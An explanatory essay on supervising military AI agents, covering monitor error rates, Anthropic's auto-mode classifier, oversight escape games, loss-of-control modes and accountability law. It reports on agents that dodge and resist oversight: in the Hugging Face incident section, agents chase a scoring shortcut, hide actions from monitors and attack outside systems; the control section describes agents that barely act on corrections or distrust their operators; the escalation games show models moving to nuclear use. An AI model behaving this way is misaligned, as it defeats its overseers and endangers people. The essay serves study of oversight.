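The monitor could still save an officer a lot of work. If she spent two minutes on each alarm, she would need under four hours, compared with more than 330 hours to check every action. But with eleven false alarms for each real one, she may start dismissing alarms. If the monitor instead blocks actions automatically, it will stop about 100 acceptable ones.

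These proportions depend heavily on what the monitor watches. If 5% of proposed strikes were wrong, the same monitor would raise 545 alarms for every 10,000 proposed strikes, and 450 of those alarms (83%) would be real. A commander could reasonably take the monitor's alarms about strikes seriously while staff ignore most of its alarms about database searches.

Researchers usually test monitors on records in which harm is far more common than it would be in use. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists five datasets of agents' actions, in which between 41% and 53% of the records are unsafe. A monitor's precision, the share of its alarms that are real, is much higher on such a dataset than it would be in use. Its miss rate and false alarm rate don't depend directly on the share of unsafe records, so they are more useful for predicting how it will perform in use.

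*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 such records, which averaged nine turns each and half of which were unsafe. The miss and false alarm rates below are calculated from the paper's published figures. The last column applies those rates to 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful.

| Model | Miss rate | False alarm rate | Alarms (real ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 40% | about 3,960 (9) |
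| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26% | 23% | about 2,300 (7) |
| AgentDoG, a small model trained to judge agents | 11% | 61% | about 6,060 (9) |
| Llama Guard 3, a small safety filter for chat | 96% | 0.6% | about 63 (0 or 1) |

GPT-5.4's precision was 68.5% in the test but would fall to about 0.2% at this lower rate of harm. The last column is too pessimistic for everyday work, though, because Li, Luo and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, so many of the safe records contain a danger that the agent handled correctly. A monitor should raise fewer false alarms when an agent is doing something routine, such as opening a map. Newer models may also do better.

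The test was probably also too easy because the models judged complete records, including the outcome, while a monitor that blocks actions has to decide before the outcome is known. GPT-5.4 was also poor at explaining its alarms: it identified the source of the danger in 34% of the unsafe records and the type of failure in 14%. A wrong explanation would be worse than none for an officer who has thirty seconds to decide whether to overrule an alarm.

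Other tests give better results. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), an AI judge agreed with people on 202 of 210 records of computer-using agents. The comparison left out six other records on which the people disagreed with each other, and these may have been the hardest. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared 12 AI judges with expert labels on more than 1,300 records of agents using websites. Judges that received simpler input agreed with the experts more often than earlier methods did. Fixed rules raised many false alarms, rejecting runs that the experts accepted.

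### A classifier instead of permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, is the best-documented case of AI supervision replacing human approval. It used to ask users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to the later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to examine plans more closely than single commands.

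In "auto mode", which Anthropic made the default for most individual and team users in August 2026, an AI classifier decides instead:

1. Actions on a list of safe ones, such as reading a file, go ahead without a check. So do edits inside the project, which users can review later.
2. A fast filter judges everything else with a single yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and either blocks it or lets it through.
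4. After a block, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, hand control back to a person. If no person is available, the program stops.

In the first published results, the complete classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside, it missed 5.7%.

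The fast filter alone had a lower miss rate on the 52 cases, 6.6%, but wrongly flagged 8.5% of acceptable actions. If 10 of 10,000 actions were harmful, adding the slower second stage would prevent about 800 false alarms but let through roughly one more harmful action. That tradeoff makes sense for software, where a false alarm usually means one retry. An army planning to bomb a bridge next week could make the opposite choice, because a day's delay matters little and a wrong strike may kill people.

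When the classifier missed something, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Military orders can be similarly unclear about what they permit. A commander who says "keep that crossing closed" may or may not have meant his agents to shell vehicles beside a hospital.

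Anthropic later compared the classifier with 1,053 paid testers who worked on a coding task in which one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked the command 13.6% of the time, compared with 89% for the classifier. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

In the published counts, the classifier missed 116 commands. The testers blocked six of these, so 110 got past both. By the formula for joint misses, the correlation between the testers' errors and the classifier's was only about 0.09. Although their errors were nearly independent of the classifier's, the testers missed so much that they would have been of little help as a second check.

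Anthropic sells Claude Code and benefits if users let it run longer. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, but they weren't protecting their own work. A targeting officer might be more careful with lives at stake. Anthropic also reports that, among sessions its safety systems flagged, a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded these sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

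Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In an earlier post, it acknowledged that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for users who check every action carefully.

It would be dangerous for an army to copy this design unchanged, because the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations or search results. Leaving these out prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to make a bad decision and keeps hostile text in web pages from reaching it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the omitted material made the classifier worse at detecting actions that went too far. At the river, however, such a monitor would receive the commander's orders and a command to fire at certain coordinates, with no evidence of what was there. It could enforce a ban on firing near the hospital, but it could not tell whether the target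 was an ambulance.

### When the agent is stronger than its supervisor

An army could upgrade its agents every few months and leave an older, cheaper monitor in place. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied what happens as the gap in capability between the overseen model and its overseer grows. They had language models play games in which one side tries to get past oversight and the other, the guard, tries to stop it. They rated the models with Elo scores, as in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to win about one game in eleven.

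The estimated chance that oversight succeeds against a model 400 points stronger in general ability was:

- 51.7% in a debate, where a judge has to decide which of two models is right
- 13.5% in Mafia, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden opponent
- 10.0% in a task where the guard looks for a fault that another model has deliberately put into a program
- 9.4% in a war game

A judge who guesses would be right half the time, so the debate result is less impressive than it looks. The chances are estimates from lines fitted to many matches, assuming the best number of supervisory steps. They generally fell further as the gap grew.

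In the war game, which involved no combat, one model played an AI at a fictional company and tried to escape while a second monitored it. In each of five rounds, both submitted lists of actions to a third model, which narrated the results and, at the end, decided whether the AI had escaped. Each pair of models played 50 times. More capable monitors did better, but more capable models playing the AI were not noticeably better at escaping. Engels and colleagues caution that acting out an escape is very different from carrying one out.

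These percentages are poor predictors of how often a monitor would catch an agent misidentifying an ambulance, because that agent is not trying to defeat its monitor. Ordinary mistakes should be easier to catch. But a model may behave differently when observed or evade its monitor, so good test results may overstate how well supervision works in the field.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that a more capable monitor will share more of the agents' mistakes, which limits how much it helps to use a monitor as capable as the agents. A much weaker monitor may make different mistakes but also more of them, and Song's cheapest reviewer showed no benefit from being different. Combining a strong monitor with a different kind of check makes more sense than relying on either alone.

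### Who supervises the supervisor?

Critics of AI supervision can argue that it only moves the problem up a level:

1. Armies supervise agents because nobody can rule out that the agents will make serious mistakes.
2. Nobody can rule this out for a supervising AI built from a language model either.
3. So the supervising AI needs a supervisor, which needs another, and so on.
4. The chain has to stop somewhere, and at that point the army relies on something that nobody checks.

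If the argument is meant as a reason to keep the officer, it fails because it also applies to her. She makes mistakes, and so does the commander who checks her work. Armies accept some remaining risk as long as it is low enough. If agents get 5% of strikes wrong and a monitor misses 10% of those errors, 0.5% of all strikes are still wrong. People can debate whether that rate is acceptable without requiring a perfect supervisor.

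The chain can also end in something simpler than a language model, such as the 500-metre rule, which engineers can verify without another AI.

Adding supervisors can help or hurt, depending on how they are arranged. If three monitors examine the same strike and any of them can block it, an error gets through only if all three miss it. Engels and colleagues studied a different arrangement, a chain in which a trusted model supervises a stronger one, which then supervises a stronger one still. Every step in the chain has to succeed, so if each has a 90% chance of success, a chain of three steps succeeds only 73% of the time. A chain can still beat a single step because each supervisor faces a smaller gap in ability, but in games that favoured the supervised side, a single step was usually best.

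The strongest reply to the regress is that layers of supervision reduce risk when they fail for different reasons. Layers can differ in maker, method or information, and the evidence is better for some of these differences than for others. Using a different maker seems to help least, given the correlation of 0.56 among models from three companies.

Adding a different method of checking helps if it makes different errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another, cheaper type of judge and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors. In Kekatos and colleagues' simulation, however, checks of location, history and text complemented one another. A persuasive explanation cannot affect a distance calculation, although the calculation will fail if the hospital's coordinates are wrong.

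In the ambulance case, giving monitors different information looks most promising. A monitor that also receives the hospital's transport requests might flag the error when other monitors, from any company, misread the agents' pictures. Anthropic's experience offers some support for this. After Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The source of the extra information seems to matter as much as the amount, since the agent's own explanations had made the classifier worse.

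An army can test whether its layers of checking miss different errors by giving each layer the same planted errors and counting how many get past all of them. With 300 planted errors and two monitors that each miss 10%, about three should get past both if the monitors are independent, and about 16 if their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Testing each monitor separately would show a 10% miss rate in either case.

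## How failures spread and how they are contained

An error that gets past every checker may still do little harm if people find it quickly and stop the agents that relied on it. The damage depends on how many other decisions rely on the error and how long it goes unnoticed. Human checking and AI supervision differ in both respects.

### One false report at the river

Suppose the enemy hides a loudspeaker near the northern bend and plays recordings of heavy engines. An acoustic sensor reports bridging trucks, but the only vehicles there are ambulances parked under trees.

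Before the report, the agents put the chance of a crossing at this bend at 20%, or odds of one to four. Suppose the sensor is four times as likely to give such a report when trucks are present as when they are not. The report should then raise the chance to 50%. The drone's blurred picture fits ambulances and trucks equally well, so it should change nothing. But the agent that reads the picture already has the sensor report, so it labels the vehicles "probable bridging trucks". If another agent counts this label as new evidence of the same strength, and a third agent does the same with the second agent's conclusion, the odds become:

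1/4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a 94% chance

All of this confidence comes from one loudspeaker.

If people have to approve the drone flight, the movement of the guns and the strike, each approval adds a delay during which a patrol or the hospital might contradict the error. But the final proposal shows the officer a 94% probability and three sources that agree. Ramos's sources also agreed when he authorised his men to fire at the wrong location. The officer is more likely to catch the error if her screen shows that all three sources trace back to one sensor.

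Under AI supervision, the orchestrator can pass the report on, other agents can aim the guns, and a rule-checker can clear the strike within seconds. An assessment agent then finds burning vehicles where it expected trucks and records that the strike stopped a crossing. Agents watching the other two crossing points treat this record as proof that an offensive has begun. The system now treats the false report as a confirmed event, although no person has checked it.

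In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) warn of the same mechanism, in which a system's own outputs reinforce its decisions and commanders mistake a coherent picture for a true one. Their essay is an argument and reports no measurements. Human staffs can also repeat a rumour until it looks confirmed, but agents can do it faster and in more places at once.

Once somebody discovers the mistake, a program can find in seconds everything that relied on the bad sensor, provided every conclusion carries a record of its sources. A human staff would have to correct maps and briefings one by one. But the program cannot reverse the strikes. At one strike every four minutes, an hour's delay in noticing the mistake allows up to 15. The commander's limit of six strikes before dawn would stop the guns earlier, even if every agent were still treating the report as true.

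### Six ways to lose control of an agent

A commander who discovers the loudspeaker also needs the agents to respond when he corrects them. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways this control can fail and argues that most have no equivalent in older automation, since a drone that only follows waypoints cannot misinterpret an instruction.

- Interpretive divergence: the agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it. An officer tells a drone to "cover" the northern bend, meaning watch it. After reading planted intelligence about an attack, the agent prepares to fire there.
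- Correction absorption: the agent accepts a correction but barely changes what it does. Told to leave the bend alone, it plans a new route that happens to keep the bend in view.
- Belief resistance: the agent trusts its own evidence over the operator's. The officer has spoken to a patrol and reports that the vehicles are ambulances, but the agent still treats them as trucks because three sources agree.
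- Commitment irreversibility: small, permitted steps add up to something nobody can undo. At the river, flying the drone low and moving the guns forward early narrowed the officer's choice in this way.
- State divergence: the operator's picture of the agent goes out of date. She orders it to "return to the earlier target", but it has changed targets twice since she last looked.
- Cascade severance: one faulty agent sets off defensive reactions in the others. A hacked drone behaves oddly, so its neighbours become less willing to accept instructions, which makes them look hacked too.

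If the officer were wrong and the agent had correctly identified the ambulances, its resistance could save lives. Sahoo wants agents to flag disagreements and show their evidence, but to obey if the operator overrides them, unless obeying would break a coded safety limit.

### The Control Quality Score

Sahoo proposes to measure all six failures while agents work. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means full control, and the Control Quality Score is the lowest of the six. As the score falls, software outside the agents reduces what they may do:

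| Score | What the agents may do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | Continue as normal |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Continue, while the commander checks them more often |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Take reversible actions only |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Protect themselves and hold position, with a person authorising each action |
| Below 0.2 | Follow a preset safe behaviour: return to base, hold position or power down |

One of the six measures tracks an "irreversibility budget". Each action is scored from 0, for reading a database, to 1, for something like authorising a weapon's release. When an agent's total score reaches its budget, it must pause until a person authorises more. This limits how much damage accumulates, but it may not prevent the first wrong strike, because an armed agent with a budget of 5 could authorise five releases before it had to ask.

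To show how the parts fit together, Sahoo constructed a scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a contested river crossing. Each drone has a budget of 5, and the group shares a limit of 25, so they cannot all spend their full allowance. The scores are as follows:

| Measure | Start | 23 min | 28 min | 33 min | 45 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones understand orders as intended | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.92 | at least 0.86 |
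| Drones change behaviour when corrected | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.88 | at least 0.86 |
| Drones' beliefs match the commander's | 0.95 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.82 | at least 0.86 |
| Share of irreversibility budget left | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.71 | at least 0.86 |
| Drones and commander have synchronised recently | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.90 | at least 0.86 |
| Share of drones that respond and follow orders | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | at least 0.86 |
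| Control Quality Score | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.86 |

At 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data about a valuable target, and three of the eight drones accept it. The commander gets an alert and, five minutes later, tells every drone to ignore the target. Two of the three obey. The third acknowledges the order but shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from the target, so the software limits all eight drones to reversible actions. At 33 minutes, the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target and flags the false source for the whole group. By 45 minutes, the drones are back to normal operation.

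At 28 minutes the six measures average 0.78, so using the average instead of the lowest measure would have let the drones continue under closer watch.

The scenario is not an experiment, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures still need calibrating against data. Nobody has tested whether 0.6 is a sensible threshold for restricting a drone. The published numbers also depend heavily on details. The 40% response to the correction appears as 0.67 because Sahoo divides it by a target of 60%, but he seems to report the other responses undivided. Without that division, the score would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level where a person must authorise every action. The final 0.86 also requires the remaining budget to rise from 0.71. That can happen only if the commander adds to it, and Sahoo does not mention the commander doing so.

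A more serious limitation is that the score measures the commander's control over the agents but not whether their beliefs are true. Sahoo's commander doubts the target before the drones do. If the loudspeaker at the river fools the commander as well as the agents, their beliefs match and the score stays high while the guns fire on the ambulances. If one agent correctly objects, its disagreement lowers the score, and a reset might erase the only warning. The score could help a commander regain control after he learns of an error, but he still needs a patrol or another independent source to discover it.

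### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a group of AI agents got out of control in a civilian test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws and had deliberately switched off some safeguards, but it had meant to isolate the agents from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 of the agents communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

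An agent with a cyber task that was accidentally impossible started the main board on 8 July to ask for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. Another agent with the same task later began assigning work to others, acting as an orchestrator although nobody had appointed it. METR found that nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received assignments that traced back to that agent.

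A false belief also drove much of the agents' work. They quickly found a way to produce correct answers without solving their tasks, but they assumed that the scoring program would read their records and reject answers obtained this way. METR understands that OpenAI had not built such a check. The agents spent days looking for ways around it, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As with the sensor report at the river, agents passed on a claim and acted on it without testing it.

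People had several chances to notice. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says agents were already leaving one another notes in May, and an internal team saw some of this activity around 26 May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to a cyber test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Agents caused an outage on 4 July. OpenAI took the affected software offline, applied fixes and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents started the new board.

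The attack compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the attack the next day, a week after it ended. Activity on the board had already fallen sharply after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why those runs ended.

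Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes. In June the alert did reach people, but they let the test continue, so speed alone would not have been enough. OpenAI also admits that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand how important the message board was. An army needs someone who can recognise what an alert means and has the authority to stop the agents.

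The investigation has limits. METR and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They examined about 1,300 agent records, relying heavily on AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable, and some messages were missing. In roughly 7% of the records that METR evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, though only on a small scale. A monitor that judges agents by reading such records could therefore be misled.

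The incident shows that agents can organise themselves in ways nobody planned, which is a reason to test them together before fielding them. Agent Network would connect agents on purpose, so a false belief could spread there without a secret message board. An army can't use the incident to estimate how often its own agents would do something similar, because a targeting agent would have different tools and a different goal, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents without the protections it uses in its products. OpenAI says its normal review system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, but METR did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

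### When the enemy also has agents

So far, only one army in the river example has had agents. If the enemy has them too, its agents may treat a mistaken strike on the far bank as the start of an offensive and fire back at the guns. The first army's agents then treat this fire as proof of an attack, and the exchange can grow even if every shot complies with the limits each commander set.

Researchers have studied this kind of spiral with language models, mostly in nuclear crises. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. A turn worked as follows:

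1. Each model assessed the crisis and predicted its opponent's next move.
2. It announced an intention and separately chose an action, which could be different. The options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.
3. Both actions took effect at the same time.
4. For nuclear-level actions, there was a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that made the action more severe than the model had chosen. The side responsible knew it was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result.

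In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Models reached full nuclear war three times, twice because an accident escalated a lesser choice.

A deadline raised the share of games in which GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons from 17% to 100%. Someone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it restrained. Targeting agents often work against a deadline, such as the four minutes at the river, so armies should test them under one.

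The rules encouraged escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a side with enough territory won the game, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. In some scenarios, a side was also told that its opportunity might not come again. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that newer models may behave differently. He did not run the same games with people, so the results don't show that human leaders would have done better.

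A larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found less escalation. It collected about 380,000 answers to multiple-choice questions from eight models. On questions about a crisis or conflict, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of choosing nuclear use, at 1.9%.

These rates are less different from Payne's than they look, because he counted games rather than decisions. His games averaged about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 1.9% chance of nuclear use, about 45% of games would include it. Payne's rules and deadlines, opponents that hit back, and the different models may explain the rest of the gap.

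Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. A single non-escalatory answer is therefore weak evidence that a model will consistently avoid escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the broader claim that nobody has a method of verifying that an advanced model will not escalate catastrophically.

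Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, so agents are more likely to respond to each other directly in a conventional exchange like the one at the river. Requiring human approval would slow the exchange and give officers time to ask whether the first shot was a mistake. An AI monitor on one side cannot discern the other side's intentions any better than an officer can. A fixed limit on strikes is useful with either human approval or an AI monitor because it doesn't depend on anyone judging the crisis correctly. After six strikes, that army's guns stop until the commander decides what to do, although an enemy could use decoys to make it reach the limit early.

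### Stopping the agents

With a human in the loop, an officer can halt strikes by withholding approval. Under AI supervision, a halt order has to reach every agent, and each agent needs a safe action to take when it receives the order.

If jamming cuts the link, the order won't arrive. Engineers can prepare for this by giving agents permission that expires. In Sahoo's design, agents confirm their state with the operator at regular checkpoints, and an agent that misses one may take only reversible actions until contact returns. His drones check in every 15 minutes. Suppose armed agents followed the same schedule, and the commander learned about the ambulances one minute after a checkpoint, with the link already down. The agents could continue for another 14 minutes. At one strike every four minutes, that is enough time for three more strikes.

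Shorter intervals would reduce that risk but make it easier for an enemy to stop the agents by jamming them. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance". An enemy could also fake signs of a faulty sensor or a hacked drone to make the army restrict agents that are working properly. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them unpredictably, which might stop an enemy from manipulating the score precisely but would do little against jamming that blocks every checkpoint.

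Similarly, isolating a faulty drone from the network prevents it from spreading false reports but may also prevent a halt order from reaching it. Sahoo's plan includes contacting isolated agents directly, retrieving them or switching them off, so the army would need a separate channel that still reaches them.

When many agents run on the same model, one flaw may affect them all, and stopping the model everywhere is harder than stopping one agent. OpenAI stopped the cyber tests on 20 July and reported by 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the attack. It stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. The model was unreleased and inside one company. An army might have copies on ships, on drones and at headquarters in several countries, and it would need an accurate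 list of them before an emergency.

Shutting down the model completely would also remove every useful agent built on it. If the monitor runs on the same model, the army loses the monitor too. Building the monitor on a different model avoids this and makes correlated errors less likely. Human approval only partly avoids the problem, because an officer whose staff have let agents do all the plotting may struggle to manage the crossing without them.

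Sahoo's safe behaviours are to return to base, hold position or power down, but each can be dangerous. A drone that powers down in flight may fall on friendly troops, and one that holds position may be an easy target. An aircraft carrying wounded soldiers should usually finish its journey. The fallback therefore has to suit what the machine is doing, and someone has to choose it beforehand.

Missile defence is the clearest example of this difficulty, because nobody can recall an interceptor after launch. A rule that permits only reversible actions would leave a ship defenceless whenever it lost contact. Its commander could instead let the system keep firing at a narrow class of fast, incoming targets while the crew watches. But this exception would also let the system continue making a mistake after the link fails. The Patriot crew's radar showed the Tornado as the kind of missile that such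 a rule would let the system shoot down.

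## Who answers for harm under each arrangement

Suppose nobody stops the guns at the river, and the people in the ambulances die. Their families will want to know who is responsible, which can mean four things. Moral blame belongs to a person who acted badly and could have acted better. Criminal liability requires a court to find that someone committed a defined crime, usually with proof of what that person knew or intended. State responsibility obliges a government to answer for its forces, whether or not any individual is guilty. The fourth meaning is the attacker's duty to explain what happened. JURIST's *UN demands investigation into US-Israeli strike on Iranian girls' school* (2026) reports that after missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026, the UN Human Rights Office called on the attacking forces to investigate, publish their findings and ensure redress for the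 victims.

An officer may deserve blame for a careless approval that no court would treat as a crime, and a government may pay compensation without explaining what happened.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no person meets the usual conditions for blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons would create such gaps. His argument runs roughly as follows:

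1. An army can fight justly only if people can fairly hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon chooses targets for reasons that it has partly learned from experience, so nobody can fully predict its choices.
3. Its programmers are not to blame for a choice that they could neither predict nor control, especially if they warned the army about this.
4. The commander is not to blame either, because his orders did not determine which target the weapon would choose.
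5. The machine is not to blame, because nobody can meaningfully punish something that cannot suffer.
6. So nobody is to blame, and armies should not use such weapons.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices that adults cannot fully control but are too young to bear full responsibility for them.

The first premise is too strong if it means that someone must be at fault for every death. Careful soldiers sometimes kill civilians through reasonable mistakes, and few people think this alone makes a war unjust. It is harder to reject the weaker premise that an army shouldn't choose a system under which nobody answers for mistakes that proper care would have prevented.

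A common reply to the fourth premise is that a commander accepts the risk when he deploys the weapon, just as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thought that blaming the commander became less fair as weapons made more of their own choices. But people can deserve blame for taking a risk without choosing the outcome. Someone who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though the dog chose which child to attack. This assumes the owner knew, or could have found out, that the dog was dangerous. Likewise, the reply works if the commander could have learned how often his agents make mistakes and under what conditions, but not if nobody could have told him.

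Other critics think that many people bear responsibility for such harm. In 2013 Marcus Schulzke argued that the people who decide how an autonomous weapon may act, both military and civilian, share responsibility for what it does. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that people make a series of decisions before any such system reaches the battlefield, so a chain of responsibility "is always present". Such a chain shows that people contributed to the harm, but not that any of them was at fault. A programmer, a tester and a commander might each do careful work and still field a system that shells ambulances. And if several people each made a small mistake, each can blame the others.

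A state can be liable even if no individual is at fault. The Hague Convention of 1907 on land warfare makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and liable to pay compensation for violations. A state also answers for soldiers who exceed their orders, so it would struggle to escape liability by claiming that an AI agent had exceeded its orders. But a reasonable mistake may not violate the law, and then the state may owe nothing. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, proposed in 2016 that states should be liable for serious violations by autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. Compensation would help victims' families, but it wouldn't identify who had been careless or stop them from doing the same again.

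### The officer who approved the strike

If a person approved the strike, investigators can at least identify that person. The log records that the officer at the river accepted the proposal, but she may not deserve the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the system and its makers.

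One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve was stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had sent a signal to close it. The operators thought the valve was shut and made the accident worse, and many people blamed them. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also acted on an indicator that was wrong.

A fair way to judge the officer is to ask whether a careful person with the same screen and the same amount of time would have refused. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues found that people approve far more harmful actions when the screen shows only a short description. If more than half of the people in her position would have approved the strike, we can't infer much about her as an officer from her approval, and the person who chose the screen deserves more of the blame. If Davidovic is right, the agents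 had also made most of the decision before she saw it.

However, the moral crumple zone can become an excuse for carelessness. The officer was careless if her screen showed a red cross and she accepted the strike within two seconds, or if she had time to call the patrol on the bank, knew she should, and didn't. Investigators can recognize such carelessness only if they know what the screen showed and how long she looked at it.

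A court would be unlikely to convict her of deliberately attacking civilians if she honestly believed the ambulances were bridging trucks, because she would have lacked the required intent. Military law could still punish her for neglecting a duty, such as making a mandatory call to the patrol.

An officer on the loop can become a moral crumple zone even more easily, taking the blame for a failure she had little control over. The log records that she did not cancel the strike, but not whether she saw the countdown. Her commander may blame her for missing one strike among the forty on her screen.

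### Command responsibility without a criminal subordinate

Under AI supervision, no officer approved the strike, so prosecutors might consider whether the commander is liable. Command responsibility is the legal rule that makes a superior liable for subordinates' crimes if the superior knew or should have known of them and failed to prevent or punish them. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), contains one version of the rule. The table applies that version's main elements to a monitor and to the commander above it.

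| Element | The monitor | The commander above it |
|---|---|---|
| The superior had effective control over the subordinates | It can block strikes, but the ICC tries only people | Met if he could limit, halt or withdraw the agents |
| The subordinates committed a crime | Not met, because agents cannot have criminal intent | Not met, for the same reason |
| The superior knew or should have known | It may hold the relevant data, but it has no guilty mind | Depends on test results, alarms and earlier errors |
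| The superior failed to prevent, punish or report the crime | It can block or report an action, but it cannot punish anyone | Met if he had grounds to stop the agents and left them running |

The Rome Statute also requires that the crime result from the superior's failure to control the forces properly.

A supervising AI cannot be the responsible superior, even if it controls the agents more closely than any person does. Deleting a faulty supervising AI is not a punishment, because an army would also delete one that was merely out of date.

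The larger obstacle to convicting the commander is that there may be no crime by a subordinate. If a technician switches off the monitor so that the guns can shell civilians, the technician has committed a crime, and the rule can apply to his commander. If the agents misidentify the ambulances, no subordinate has committed a crime, so the rule does not apply, however careless the commander was. Prosecutors could charge the commander directly for launching the attack, but they would have to prove his own state of mind.

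What the commander knew therefore still matters. If 0.5% of strikes are wrong despite the monitor, there is a 63% chance of at least one wrong strike in 200. The commander can know this without knowing which strike to stop, and he would also expect some mistakes from a human staff. Knowing about a specific weakness is different. If a test report shows that the agents mistake ambulances for trucks in two out of ten thermal images, and he lets them fire at night on thermal images alone, he has knowingly taken a serious risk with people's lives.

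An alarm that a commander never read could also count against him. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander can have reason to know of a crime if warning information was available to him, even if he had not looked at it. AI supervision produces a lot of this information because a monitor can log every alarm. If only one alarm in twelve is real, a court would have to decide how many a reasonable commander would read. A commander should not escape blame by arranging not to receive alarms.

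Ignorance is a much weaker defence for an officer who read a warning and let the agents carry on, as OpenAI's staff did before the attack on Hugging Face.

### Tracing one strike through four parties

Suppose the commander tells an orchestrator to keep the northern bend closed. The orchestrator creates a sub-agent and instructs it to confirm that bridging equipment is present and prepare to fire. No person writes or reads this instruction. The orchestrator also fails to pass on the hospital's request for transport. The sub-agent reports bridging trucks, the monitor reads its summary and allows the strike, and nine people in the ambulances die.

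The commander chose to use the system and set its limits. How much blame he deserves depends on whether he knew the orchestrator could create sub-agents, and whether anyone had tested this. If the system's certificate covered only agents started by people, he took a risk nobody had measured. If it also covered sub-agents, he could reasonably rely on it, as he relies on the certificate for an artillery fuse. Either way, a criminal conviction is unlikely without evidence that he foresaw the danger to civilians.

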